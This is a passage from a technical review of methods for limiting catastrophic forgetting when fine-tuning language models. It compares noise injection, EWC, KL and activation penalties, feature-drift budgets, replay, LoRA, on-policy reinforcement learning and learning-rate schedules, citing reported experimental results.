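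Experiments on language models mostly show that moderate noise does little harm to general knowledge. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added random noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way on the Alpaca instruction set gave answers that beat a reference model's 64.7% of the time, up from 29.8% without noise. It also reproduced its training answers less closely and did slightly better on a different instruction set, which suggests less overfitting. But its scores on MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests were about the same as without noise, so the large improvement in conversation came with no visible gain in retained knowledge.

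*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) added noise to hidden activations during LoRA training and tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Score without noise | Range of scores with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.86 | 11.67–12.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.81 | 25.27–25.85 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.43 | 18.29–18.75 |
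| Gemma-3-1B | 14.92 | 13.63–14.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.01 | 29.00–30.28 |

Every noise setting helped the Qwen model and hurt the Gemma model. For Mistral, 3 of the 20 noise settings scored above ordinary fine-tuning, 1 tied and 16 scored below. The comparison has no scores from before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether ordinary fine-tuning caused any forgetting for noise to prevent. The noisy runs also used extra loss terms that reward consistent outputs, so even the Qwen gain may not come from the noise.

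In *HyPe*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence for retained representations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text, on movie-review sentiment while adding noise between layers. They then froze the model and trained a simple linear classifier on each layer for four other tasks. These classifiers did better overall than those trained after ordinary fine-tuning, mainly in the upper layers.

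The curvature penalty may not explain the gain. In tests of the same method on another model, BERT, some of the best results came from noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001. At that level, the summed curvature is multiplied by ½ × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would have to reach 200 million to add 0.01 to the loss. Yuan and colleagues also turned off dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, when they added their noise. On BERT, the average score was 79.15 with dropout alone, 79.92 with both and 80.75 with noise alone. Without a run that used neither, we can't tell how much of the gain came from turning off dropout.

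The clearest reduction in forgetting comes from perturbations chosen to raise the loss, not from random ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six tasks in sequence. For some examples in each batch, they searched for the small change to the embeddings that raised the loss most. This reduced average forgetting of earlier tasks from 3.42 to 2.70 points, while average final performance rose from 55.21 to 55.90. It also reduced forgetting by 0.11 to 1.50 points when added to each of three other training methods. These differences are small, the test sets had 200 examples per task, and the results cover forgetting of tasks learned during the experiment, not of knowledge from pretraining.

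A worst-case perturbation of length ε also has a first-order term, but that term equals ε‖g‖ and is never negative, because the training program chooses a new direction for each example to raise the loss as much as possible. The term therefore always penalizes sensitivity. A persona vector keeps the same direction for every example, whether that raises or lowers the loss.

### Which of the three is a regularizer

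Only small zero-mean noise clearly counts as regularization in the strict sense. It adds a penalty that favours smooth functions, or small weights in the simplest case. This does not necessarily prevent forgetting, because the original model may not be smooth in that way. Weight decay has the same limitation.

A fixed offset does not qualify because its first-order term moves the endpoint of training by an amount the developer chooses without reference to the original weights.

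Ablation acts partly as a constraint and partly as an offset. Removing the gradient along a direction works like a constraint, and in the linear example it holds the trait at its original value, as an infinitely strong penalty on that axis would. In a real model the constraint is imperfect, because updates made for other reasons can still move the activations along the ablated direction, and other directions can carry the same concept. Changing the forward pass also adds an offset. Even a perfect constraint would protect only the directions the developer selects, so preserving general ability this way would require knowing which directions that ability depends on.

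## How do penalties on weights, outputs and features limit forgetting?

In continual learning, where models learn one task after another, a standard defence against forgetting is to penalize the model's distance from a reference, usually the model before the new task. These penalties are regularizers in the strict sense. They differ in whether they compare weights, outputs or features, and on which inputs.

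| Penalty | What it holds near the original | Inputs it needs | What the developer stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight distance | All weights equally | None | Original weights |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights, according to importance | Old data, once, before training | Original weights and one importance per weight |
| KL penalty | Output probabilities | Usually the new task's | Original model or its outputs |
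| Squared activation distance | Activations | The new task's, or saved old ones | Original model or its activations |

With LoRA, the original model takes no extra storage, because switching off the adapter restores it. Running it on every batch still costs time.

### Weights and their importance

The squared weight distance, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², uses no old data, so it penalizes harmful and harmless changes of the same size equally. In the linear example, it halved both the skill and the trait.

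Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which dates from 2017, tries to protect only the weights that old tasks depend on:

total loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i. In practice it is the average, over examples of the old tasks, of

(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the answer y. A weight has a large Fᵢ if changing it slightly would change the probabilities of old answers a lot. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the Bayesian derivation. What the old data imply about the weights becomes the prior for the new task, and near the old optimum the negative logarithm of that prior is roughly quadratic, with the Fisher information as its curvature. The full Fisher information is a matrix that also covers interactions between weights, but it is far too large to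 store, so EWC usually keeps only the diagonal.

Suppose that in the linear example an old ability depends only on the second axis. With importances of 0 and 9, the loss is ‖w − d‖² + 9w₂², and training ends at (4, 0.3). The skill is intact and the side effect almost disappears, much as with the offset (0, 3). The developer needs to know which axis the old ability depends on, but not how large the side effect would be.

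Some evidence suggests that this weighting targets the changes most relevant to forgetting. *MixSD* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, measured how strongly each model's weight changes aligned with directions of high Fisher information. Within each of three model sizes, greater alignment was associated with more forgetting (correlations of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57). *MixSD* concludes that the direction of a weight change predicts forgetting much better than its size.

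Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested a penalty of this kind on LoRA. Their method, LaLoRA, calculates an importance for each weight in the adapter's two thin matrices, A and B, and penalizes changes from the weights' starting values. B starts at zero, so changing A alone has no effect on the output. The diagonal formula therefore gives every weight in A zero importance, and the penalty acts only on B.

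They trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics and measured forgetting on three tests of commonsense and science reasoning. The table shows averages over three runs for a weak and a strong version of each penalty.

| Training | Old abilities | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Squared distance, weak | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, weak | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Squared distance, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |
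| LaLoRA, strong | 64.9% | 24.0% |

The weak squared-distance penalty preserved 2.4 points of old ability without reducing mathematics performance, and importance weighting added almost nothing to that. The weighting mattered when the penalty was strong. Both strong penalties preserved at least 4 points, but the unweighted one reduced mathematics performance by 6.4 points, while LaLoRA, the weighted one, reduced it by only 0.8.

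One batch from each of the three old data sets was enough to estimate the importances. The test favours LaLoRA because the same data sets were used to set the penalty and to measure forgetting, whereas a developer rarely knows exactly which abilities will matter. However, estimating importances from just one data set, either the pronoun test WinoGrande or the science questions, also reduced forgetting on all three.

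*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) argues that applying EWC directly to the thin matrices is suboptimal. It calculates importances for the full weight matrix instead and reports a better balance between learning and retention than existing low-rank methods achieve.

### Output probabilities

A KL penalty ignores the weights and compares what the two models would say:

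total loss = task loss + β · average over x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence between two models' output distributions is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to each output. Models with very different weights can have a divergence of zero, and a tiny change to one sensitive weight can make it large.

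EWC approximates a KL penalty on the old tasks' inputs, but lets the developer discard those inputs after computing each weight's importance. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix on the same inputs. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their old values.

The choice of inputs matters a great deal. *TMS* (2026) proves that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the change in a model's expected score on a test is at most

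average over test inputs of √(2 · KL(π ‖ π₀))

with the divergence taken in the other direction. The guarantee is loose. If a model's probability of choosing the right one of two answers falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the divergence is 0.028 and the bound allows a change of 24 points, although the actual change is 10. More importantly, the bound needs the divergence on the test's own inputs. A developer who fine-tunes on medical questions and penalizes divergence there gets no guarantee about history.

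Divergence on the new task may still indicate how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use under many settings, then tested it on six general benchmarks. KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting. In a toy network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, it accounted for 96%.

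In the toy network, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many labelings were equally correct. For a more direct test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct labeling closest to the original model's outputs. Training on it gave the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting in the experiment, which suggests that reducing divergence from the original model reduces forgetting.

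Later results are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and data sets, even with divergence estimated on examples from the evaluation set. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set, but on a biomedical one, more divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each of its correlations is based on six models, so the reversal could be chance, but divergence on the training data is not a reliable indicator of forgetting.

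Another drawback of a KL penalty on the training inputs is that it resists the changes the new task requires. This may be why it prevented learning on the harder tiers of the artificial task mentioned earlier. Applying the penalty to other text avoids this conflict but, like replay, requires a supply of such text.

### Activations

Penalizing the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations comes closest to limiting representation drift directly. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues introduced a version for vision models, called LDIFS, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). They worked mainly with CLIP, which matches images with text, and fine-tuned it on ten image classification tasks. They measured what they call concept forgetting by freezing the fine-tuned model, training a linear classifier on its features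 for a different task, and comparing that classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the original model's features.

They first compared six existing ways to fine-tune. The methods that forgot most had moved far from the original model both in weights and in activations. Those with a squared weight penalty stayed closer on both measures and generally forgot less. Both distances therefore tracked forgetting, and this comparison could not show which mattered more. Mukhoti and colleagues conjectured that activations did, since models with very different weights can compute the same function. They therefore penalized

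(1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

where Φ(xᵢ) joins the activations from several layers into one long vector for image xᵢ, and Φ₀(xᵢ) is the same vector in the original model. The images all come from the fine-tuning data.

Models trained with LDIFS moved further from their original weights than models trained with the weight penalty, but their activations stayed closer to the original ones, and they usually forgot less. After training on photographs of house numbers, average accuracy on eight other tasks fell by 8.7 points with no penalty, 2.1 with the weight penalty and 0.3 with LDIFS. When models were trained on traffic signs, the two penalties preserved accuracy on other tasks about equally well, but accuracy on the signs themselves was 98.5% with no penalty, 95.0% with the weight penalty and 97.8% with LDIFS.

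Penalizing drift on satellite images also kept activations close to their original values on photographs of animals and traffic signs. This result is encouraging for developers without old data, but it comes from image classifiers. The measure used can also understate forgetting, because training a new classifier can recover information that the model still has but no longer uses.

A small newer study of CLIP, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026), tentatively supports the emphasis on activations. Xia trained 48 models and measured how much of their accuracy on an unrelated image test they kept. Retained accuracy correlated more strongly with the similarity between the original and fine-tuned activations (a rank correlation of 0.96) than with the size of the weight change (0.84), but the difference was within statistical uncertainty. Higher learning rates increased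 both drift and forgetting, which accounts for part of both correlations.

One of Xia's comparisons does separate the two. Training only the network's last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than training the whole network at a lower rate. Yet the first model kept 83.8% of its original accuracy on the unrelated test, while the second kept only 22.3%.

### Function vectors

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, penalize drift in a much smaller set of activations. When a language model's prompt contains several worked examples of a task, a few attention heads have an especially large effect on whether the model performs the task correctly. The researchers take the ten most influential heads, average each head's output over many such prompts, and add the averages to get a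 function vector, which can make the model perform the task without examples.

They trained four chat models on sequences of language tasks and found that an old ability tended to decline as its function vector moved, and to recover as the vector moved back. Adding the original vector to the fine-tuned model restored an average of 7.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. Subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised one model's score on the same test from 39.5 to 49.1. These figures use the best of several layers, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Still, a vector could not restore an ability that training had erased, so much of the loss must have been recoverable, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

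Jiang and colleagues use two penalties to prevent this. One is the squared-distance idea again, applied on the new task's inputs to the ten heads' outputs. The other is a KL penalty with an unusual reference:

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_prev(·|x, h + v))

Here π_prev is the model before training on the current task, and v is that task's function vector, which is added to one layer of π_prev. The penalty encourages the model being trained to perform the task as π_prev would with v added.

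It combines a vector with a reference, but makes the vector part of the target, so the trained model learns to reproduce the vector's effect. In preventative steering, the model learns to compensate for the vector instead. In the linear example, training toward this target pulls the deployed shift toward v, whereas preventative steering leaves it at d − v.

On one sequence of text-generation tasks, ordinary LoRA training reduced Llama-3-8B's average general score from 56.6 to 45.5, but the score fell only to 53.2 with the two penalties added. The average score with worked examples in the prompt fell from 60.6 to 39.9 with LoRA alone and to 55.2 with the penalties. The penalties also slightly improved the model's performance on the new tasks. On two of four sequences, however, Mistral-7B's general score was lower with the penalties than with LoRA alone.

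### Budgets for individual features

A raw activation mixes many concepts, so penalizing all of its movement may block changes that the new task needs. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves a model's activations on 200 examples of each old task, passes them through a sparse autoencoder, and penalizes drift in the resulting features. Compared with penalizing raw activations, this reduced average forgetting on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied language tasks, from 3.33 to 1.47 points for Mistral-7B and from 0.96 to 0.69 points for Vicuna-7B. Adjusting the penalty's strength during training had at least as large an effect, reducing forgetting in a Llama model from 2.38 to 0.46 points.

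Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, go further and give each feature its own limit. Of all these methods, theirs is the closest to a true regularizer with the selectivity that steering vectors promise. They define the drift of feature i as its average absolute change over text tokens,

dᵢ = average |fᵢ − fᵢ⁰|

where fᵢ⁰ is the feature's value in the original model. They then minimize the task loss under two constraints:

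dᵢ ≤ ε_s for features to preserve

dᵢ ≥ ε_p · mᵢ for features the new task uses

The first constraint allows each preserved feature to drift only slightly. The second requires some change in the features the task uses, so the model cannot avoid forgetting by learning nothing. The score mᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how active feature i and its closest neighbours are when the original model processes the new task's data.

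Hard constraints are difficult to impose on a neural network, so the method gives each constraint a multiplier μ, a price for violating it, and subtracts a cost aμ² to keep the price finite. For the first constraint, the best price can be worked out exactly:

max over μ ≥ 0 of [μ(dᵢ − ε_s) − aμ²] = max(0, dᵢ − ε_s)² / 4a

The final loss is then

task loss + β · average of pᵢ max(0, dᵢ − ε_s)² + α · average of max(0, ε_p mᵢ − dᵢ)²

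where pᵢ says how strongly to preserve feature i. A feature within its budget costs nothing, and one that exceeds it costs more the further it goes. EWC is a special case: replace features with weights, use Fisher information for pᵢ, set the budget to zero and drop the last term.

The data-free variant sets pᵢ = 1 − mᵢ and measures drift only on the new task's text. It protects features that the new task doesn't use, but doesn't measure how they behave on old tasks. The replay variant stores activations from 200 training sequences per old task and protects every feature on those sequences, with a drift budget of one standard deviation per feature.

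Ning and colleagues tested both variants on TRACE and on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100 after the whole sequence, over three runs.

| Method | Storage per task | TRACE, Gemma-2 9B | TRACE, Llama-3.1-8B | MedCL, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 37.9 | 55.6 | 48.2 |
| EWC | 6.5 GB | 52.4 | 56.4 | 47.7 |
| Data-free variant | 197 KB | 53.9 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
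| SAE-FD | 1.4 GB | 56.5 | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| Replay variant | 1.4 GB | 55.9 | 60.1 | 62.0 |

The data-free variant beats EWC in every column, but not by much. For Gemma, the margin on TRACE is 1.5 points, which is no larger than the typical variation between runs, and the margin on MedCL is about the same size as that variation. With Llama, EWC retained more of what the model had learned (97.3% against 93.0%) but scored lower overall because the model learned less with it.

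The data-free variant has a clearer advantage in storage. It needs one number per feature, or 16,384 numbers at each of three layers, while EWC needs a reference value and an importance value for every trainable weight. The data-free variant also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, but all tasks share it.

The replay variant's large lead on MedCL comes mostly from two of the ten tasks, both of which involve checking claims. On TRACE it did about as well as SAE-FD, but a training step took 2.3 seconds, compared with 6.5 for SAE-FD. In single runs on TRACE, removing either constraint from the loss lowered the data-free variant's score, which was 53.8 with both, 48.0 with only the budget, 38.5 with only the required movement and 35.1 with neither.

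To explain why weight penalties do worse, Ning and colleagues measured how much protecting one task constrains the features of another. They took the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher importance for task A and calculated how much each task's features overlap with what those neurons write to the residual stream. The collateral ratio is task B's overlap divided by task A's, so a ratio of 1 means the protection restricts both tasks equally.

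| What is protected | TRACE | MedCL |
|---|---|---|
| Important neurons | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Important features | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Protecting neurons for one task therefore restricts another task's features almost as much as its own. The calculation for features is only analogous because it compares sets of features with each other. The gap between the rows is therefore a rough guide, but it is consistent with EWC's results on TRACE. At a very high penalty strength, Gemma retained 99.1% of what it learned, but its average score just after learning each task was 41.2, compared with 56.4 without protection. At the chosen strength, it learned normally and retained 89.6%.

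TRACE and MedCL mainly measure whether a model forgets tasks it learned earlier in the same sequence. It is still unclear how well feature budgets protect knowledge from pretraining, which MMLU measures.

### A reference and a fixed push

Every one of these penalties compares the model with something: its original weights, its earlier outputs or its activations. When training starts, the model is identical to its reference, so a plain distance penalty is zero and exerts no pull. As the weights move away, the pull back grows. For squared weight distance it is

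2λ(θ₀ − θ)

which always points toward the original weights.

A fixed offset does not compare the model with a reference, so it acts at full strength from the first step, however little the model has changed. A developer who wants both a vector's selectivity and a limit on drift could add a penalty to the same run. In the linear example, the overshooting offset (0, 9) leaves the trait at −6. Adding a squared penalty of strength 1 along that axis would leave it at −3.

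## How do replay, low-rank adapters and on-policy data limit forgetting?

Developers can also reduce forgetting without adding a penalty, by changing the training examples, restricting how training can change the weights, or adjusting the size of each step. In several experiments, these choices had far larger effects than the 3.6-point drop in MMLU that ordinary training caused in Runjin Chen's preliminary run.

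### Replay without the original data

Replay mixes old data into the new training set, so the loss rises if the model gets worse at the old data. In the linear example, suppose half of the training examples are old text that requires no shift. The loss is then ‖w − d‖² + ‖w‖², and training ends at d/2, as it did with the squared penalty. A real model can do better because its weights can shift activations on medical questions and leave them unchanged on history questions.

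Most people who fine-tune a model don't have its original training data. Companies that release a model's weights rarely release the data too, for reasons that include trade secrets, licensing and privacy. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) instead replayed passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They assumed that any large sample of the web resembles the original training data.

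The study fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 chat models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five small writing tasks such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. Each run used LoRA and 1,000 examples, and was repeated with seven random seeds. Some runs added one web passage per training example, some added a KL penalty on the new task's inputs, and some added both. The table shows averages over models and tasks. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general tests, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test. The gain is the rise, from about 81, in a measure of how closely the model's answers resemble reference answers.

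| Training | Forgetting | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Replay and weak KL penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Stronger KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Replay and stronger KL penalty | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay alone prevented about two thirds of the forgetting with almost no loss on the new task, and adding a weak KL penalty halved the forgetting that remained. The last combination eliminated forgetting but lost two fifths of the gain on the new task. Replay at this rate also doubles the computation. Replaying three passages per example reduced forgetting only slightly further, to 4.6 points, and replaying seven did no better than three.

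Larger models forgot more. Without protection, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's starting score. These losses are very large for 1,000 examples. The study used the same learning rate in every run, and a lower rate might have prevented some of the damage without replay.

### Replay data from the model itself

Another substitute for the original data is text that the model generates before fine-tuning. If the replayed answers to a prompt x come from the original model π₀, the average loss on them is

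average over y from π₀ of [−log π(y|x)] = KL(π₀ ‖ π) + constant

where π is the model in training. Self-generated replay is therefore a KL penalty estimated from samples, applied to whatever prompts the developer chooses. Like other distance penalties, it exerts no pull on average when training starts, whereas text by other writers pulls the model toward their style from the first step. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a related argument: to leading order, the forgetting caused by one update is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the models before and after it, measured on old prompts.

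The developer still needs prompts, but the model can generate them. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way and mixed answers to them with medical training data. With the model's own answers, its average on four difficult general tests fell from 39.00 to 38.81. Eight public data sets used in the same way gave averages between 35.91 and 38.81, so the self-generated data matched the best of them. Filtered answers from three models raised the average to 39.21. The experiment covers only one base model.

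*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a larger recent example. Drayson adapted NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to improve its Welsh, its knowledge of British culture and its use of a computer terminal. Answers generated by the original model made up 22% of the training examples. NVIDIA publishes its training data, so Drayson could also replay some of it. School mathematics scores stayed level (93.6% before training, 94.0% after), while Welsh and terminal use improved substantially.

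There was no run without replay at that size. In trials on a 4-billion-parameter version, instruction following fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without self-generated replay and to 88.2% with it. Mathematics fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. Other settings also changed between these trials, so they are weak evidence for or against replay. The replay conversations were mostly chat and instructions, which may be why mathematics didn't recover. Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated data, but couldn't get enough variety for it to make a meaningful difference.

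### What a low-rank constraint leaves free

LoRA limits the rank of each weight change but not its size. A rank-one adapter, for example, can move a layer's output along only one line, but by any distance. This is why Sliwa and colleagues could reduce forgetting further by adding a penalty.

LoRA's reputation for protecting old abilities comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After training on 20 billion tokens of code, models scored 61.7% on tests of earlier abilities with rank-256 LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on coding instructions, models scored 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. Models trained with lower ranks forgot less. In mathematics, however, models trained with rank-256 LoRA forgot nearly as much as those with full fine-tuning (they scored 56.7% and 55.9% after instruction training).

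*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA also learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning in BERT, an older and much smaller model. When BERT learned several language tasks in sequence, forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still gave higher final accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because the LoRA models had learned less to begin with.

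*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on forgetting. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 178 treatment guidelines of Brazil's public health system, which other language models had rewritten as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles and questions with answers. The smaller training set used rewrites from one model, and the larger used rewrites from four. The researchers compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, and full fine-tuning with an equal share of FineWeb, a mostly English collection of web text, mixed in. The last column below averages three Portuguese medical tests, a Brazilian university entrance exam and IFEval.

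| Training | True/false on guidelines | Open questions on guidelines | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 27.9% | 68.8% |
| Smaller set, full fine-tuning | 69.6% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| Smaller set, LoRA | 67.2% | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| Smaller set, replay | 63.8% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| Larger set, full fine-tuning | 71.1% | 86.3% | 64.1% |
| Larger set, LoRA | 70.3% | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Larger set, replay | 69.2% | 80.0% | 64.3% |

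LoRA learned less and forgot more in both cases. Replay preserved half a point on the smaller set and 0.2 points on the larger one, but lowered the score on one of the guideline tests by about six points each time. Even the half-point difference could be noise. English web text may also be a poor substitute for old data when four of the five tests are in Portuguese.

Differences in rank could explain part of the disagreement about LoRA, since a high rank removes much of its protection against forgetting. Differences in learning rate could explain more, since developers usually train LoRA at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and a higher rate causes more forgetting. Abonizio and colleagues report neither the rank nor the learning rate they used for LoRA, so their comparison can't show which method causes less forgetting when both are well tuned.

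The amount of new material also matters. On open questions, LoRA came within about a point of full fine-tuning with the smaller set but fell 9.2 points behind with the larger one, as expected if the adapter had run out of capacity. Capacity doesn't explain the extra forgetting, though, because with the smaller set LoRA learned nearly as much and still lost 6.0 points on the other tests, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning.

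Abonizio and colleagues suggest intruder dimensions as a cause, based on *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. Intruder dimensions are strong new pieces that LoRA training, unlike full fine-tuning, adds to the original matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* changed their strength after training and showed that they cause most of LoRA's forgetting. It also found that they accumulate when a model learns one task after another. Nobody measured them in the Brazilian models, so their role in those models is a guess.

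If a few strong pieces do the damage, limiting their strength should help. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, cap each singular value of the adapter at a chosen quantile of the original matrix's singular values, and report substantially less forgetting than with ordinary LoRA. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to its squared size, so with rank r and cap s,

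‖ΔW‖² ≤ r·s²

The cap makes LoRA a regularizer in the strict sense, because it limits how far the weights can move from their original values. Another option is to choose which layers get adapters. *Where to Adapt Matters* found that some layers contribute more to the new task, while adapting others does more harm to general ability.

### Training on the model's own answers

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from people or from another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Data sampled from the current model are called on-policy. They tend to cause less forgetting, because there are usually many correct answers and the model is already more likely to produce some of them.

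Suppose a model answers a question with "four" 30% of the time, "4" 10% of the time and something wrong otherwise. Training can make it always right in several ways:

| Training | "four" | "4" | Wrong | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Reward any right answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Imitate "four" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Imitate "4" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

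Rewarding any right answer keeps the original 3-to-1 preference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong answers in this way gives the always-right distribution closest to the original, as measured by KL(π ‖ π₀). Their extension of this result to a full reinforcement-learning run assumes that the models training can reach form a convex set, which is not true of neural networks. Their best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π).

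One study compared four methods on science questions to find out what in reinforcement learning prevents forgetting. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained on answers sampled from the current model, and two trained on fixed answers. In each pair, only one method also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods forgot less than the methods that used fixed answers, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. The models trained with reinforcement learning stayed close to the original, though none of the runs included a KL penalty.

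*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion with larger differences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on MMLU questions, either by imitating correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model or with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Imitation raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

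Sampling answers from the original model once isn't enough to limit forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* trained on the correct ones for two epochs (complete passes through the data), and the models still forgot a great deal. They forgot little or nothing when the researchers generated new answers at the start of every epoch. This difference is surprising because, in theory, the fixed answers should have had the same advantage as in the table above. Perhaps the model memorized the few answers it had for each prompt and lost its other ways of answering.

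The study explains the advantage of on-policy data with a simulation in which one peak of a probability distribution represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. Supervised training moves probability away from the old peak to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning shifts the new-task peak toward the target and leaves the old one alone. With one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised training. With two, it also began to forget when the target was far away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for two well-separated peaks, but assumes that the reinforcement-learning target already includes the old behaviour.

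This protection has limits. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, can prevent forgetting only when new and old data are similar enough. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tested a method that tries random weight changes and moves toward those that earn more reward. Like GRPO, this method uses rewards on the model's own answers, but the model drifted several orders of magnitude further than under GRPO and forgot old tasks. Under GRPO, old-task accuracy remained stable and had no clear relation to KL divergence.

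Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach facts, because a model that never produces the right answer gets no reward. In the Brazilian study, reinforcement learning on true/false questions alone raised accuracy on open questions from 27.9% to only 29.4%. Full fine-tuning on the rewritten guidelines raised it to 66.3% with the smaller set and 86.3% with the larger one. Reinforcement learning may be slow even on material that suits it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned science questions faster with supervised training, but kept more of its attention heads' original function with reinforcement learning.

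Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether forgetting depends on how far the activations move. In their toy network, the size of the activation change accounted for 52–55% of the variance in forgetting and various measures of weight change for 34–58%, compared with 96% for the KL measure. This is another reason to doubt that an offset would prevent much forgetting just by reducing total drift.

### How much depends on the learning rate

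For supervised training, the simplest way to limit forgetting is to lower the learning rate, but the model can then learn too little of the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach found that a lower rate reduced their tool-using model's score on the new task by only about a point. But when *Retaining by Doing* trained on the original model's answers, a rate ten times smaller reduced forgetting and the model never reached the same performance on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

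Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, change the rate during the run. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove that one training step with learning rate η raises the loss on old tasks by at most

C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where L is the current training loss and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The argument is short. A step changes the model by at most η times the size of the gradient, and the gradient's size is at most a constant times √L. To keep the first term the same throughout training, they set

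η = κ / √L

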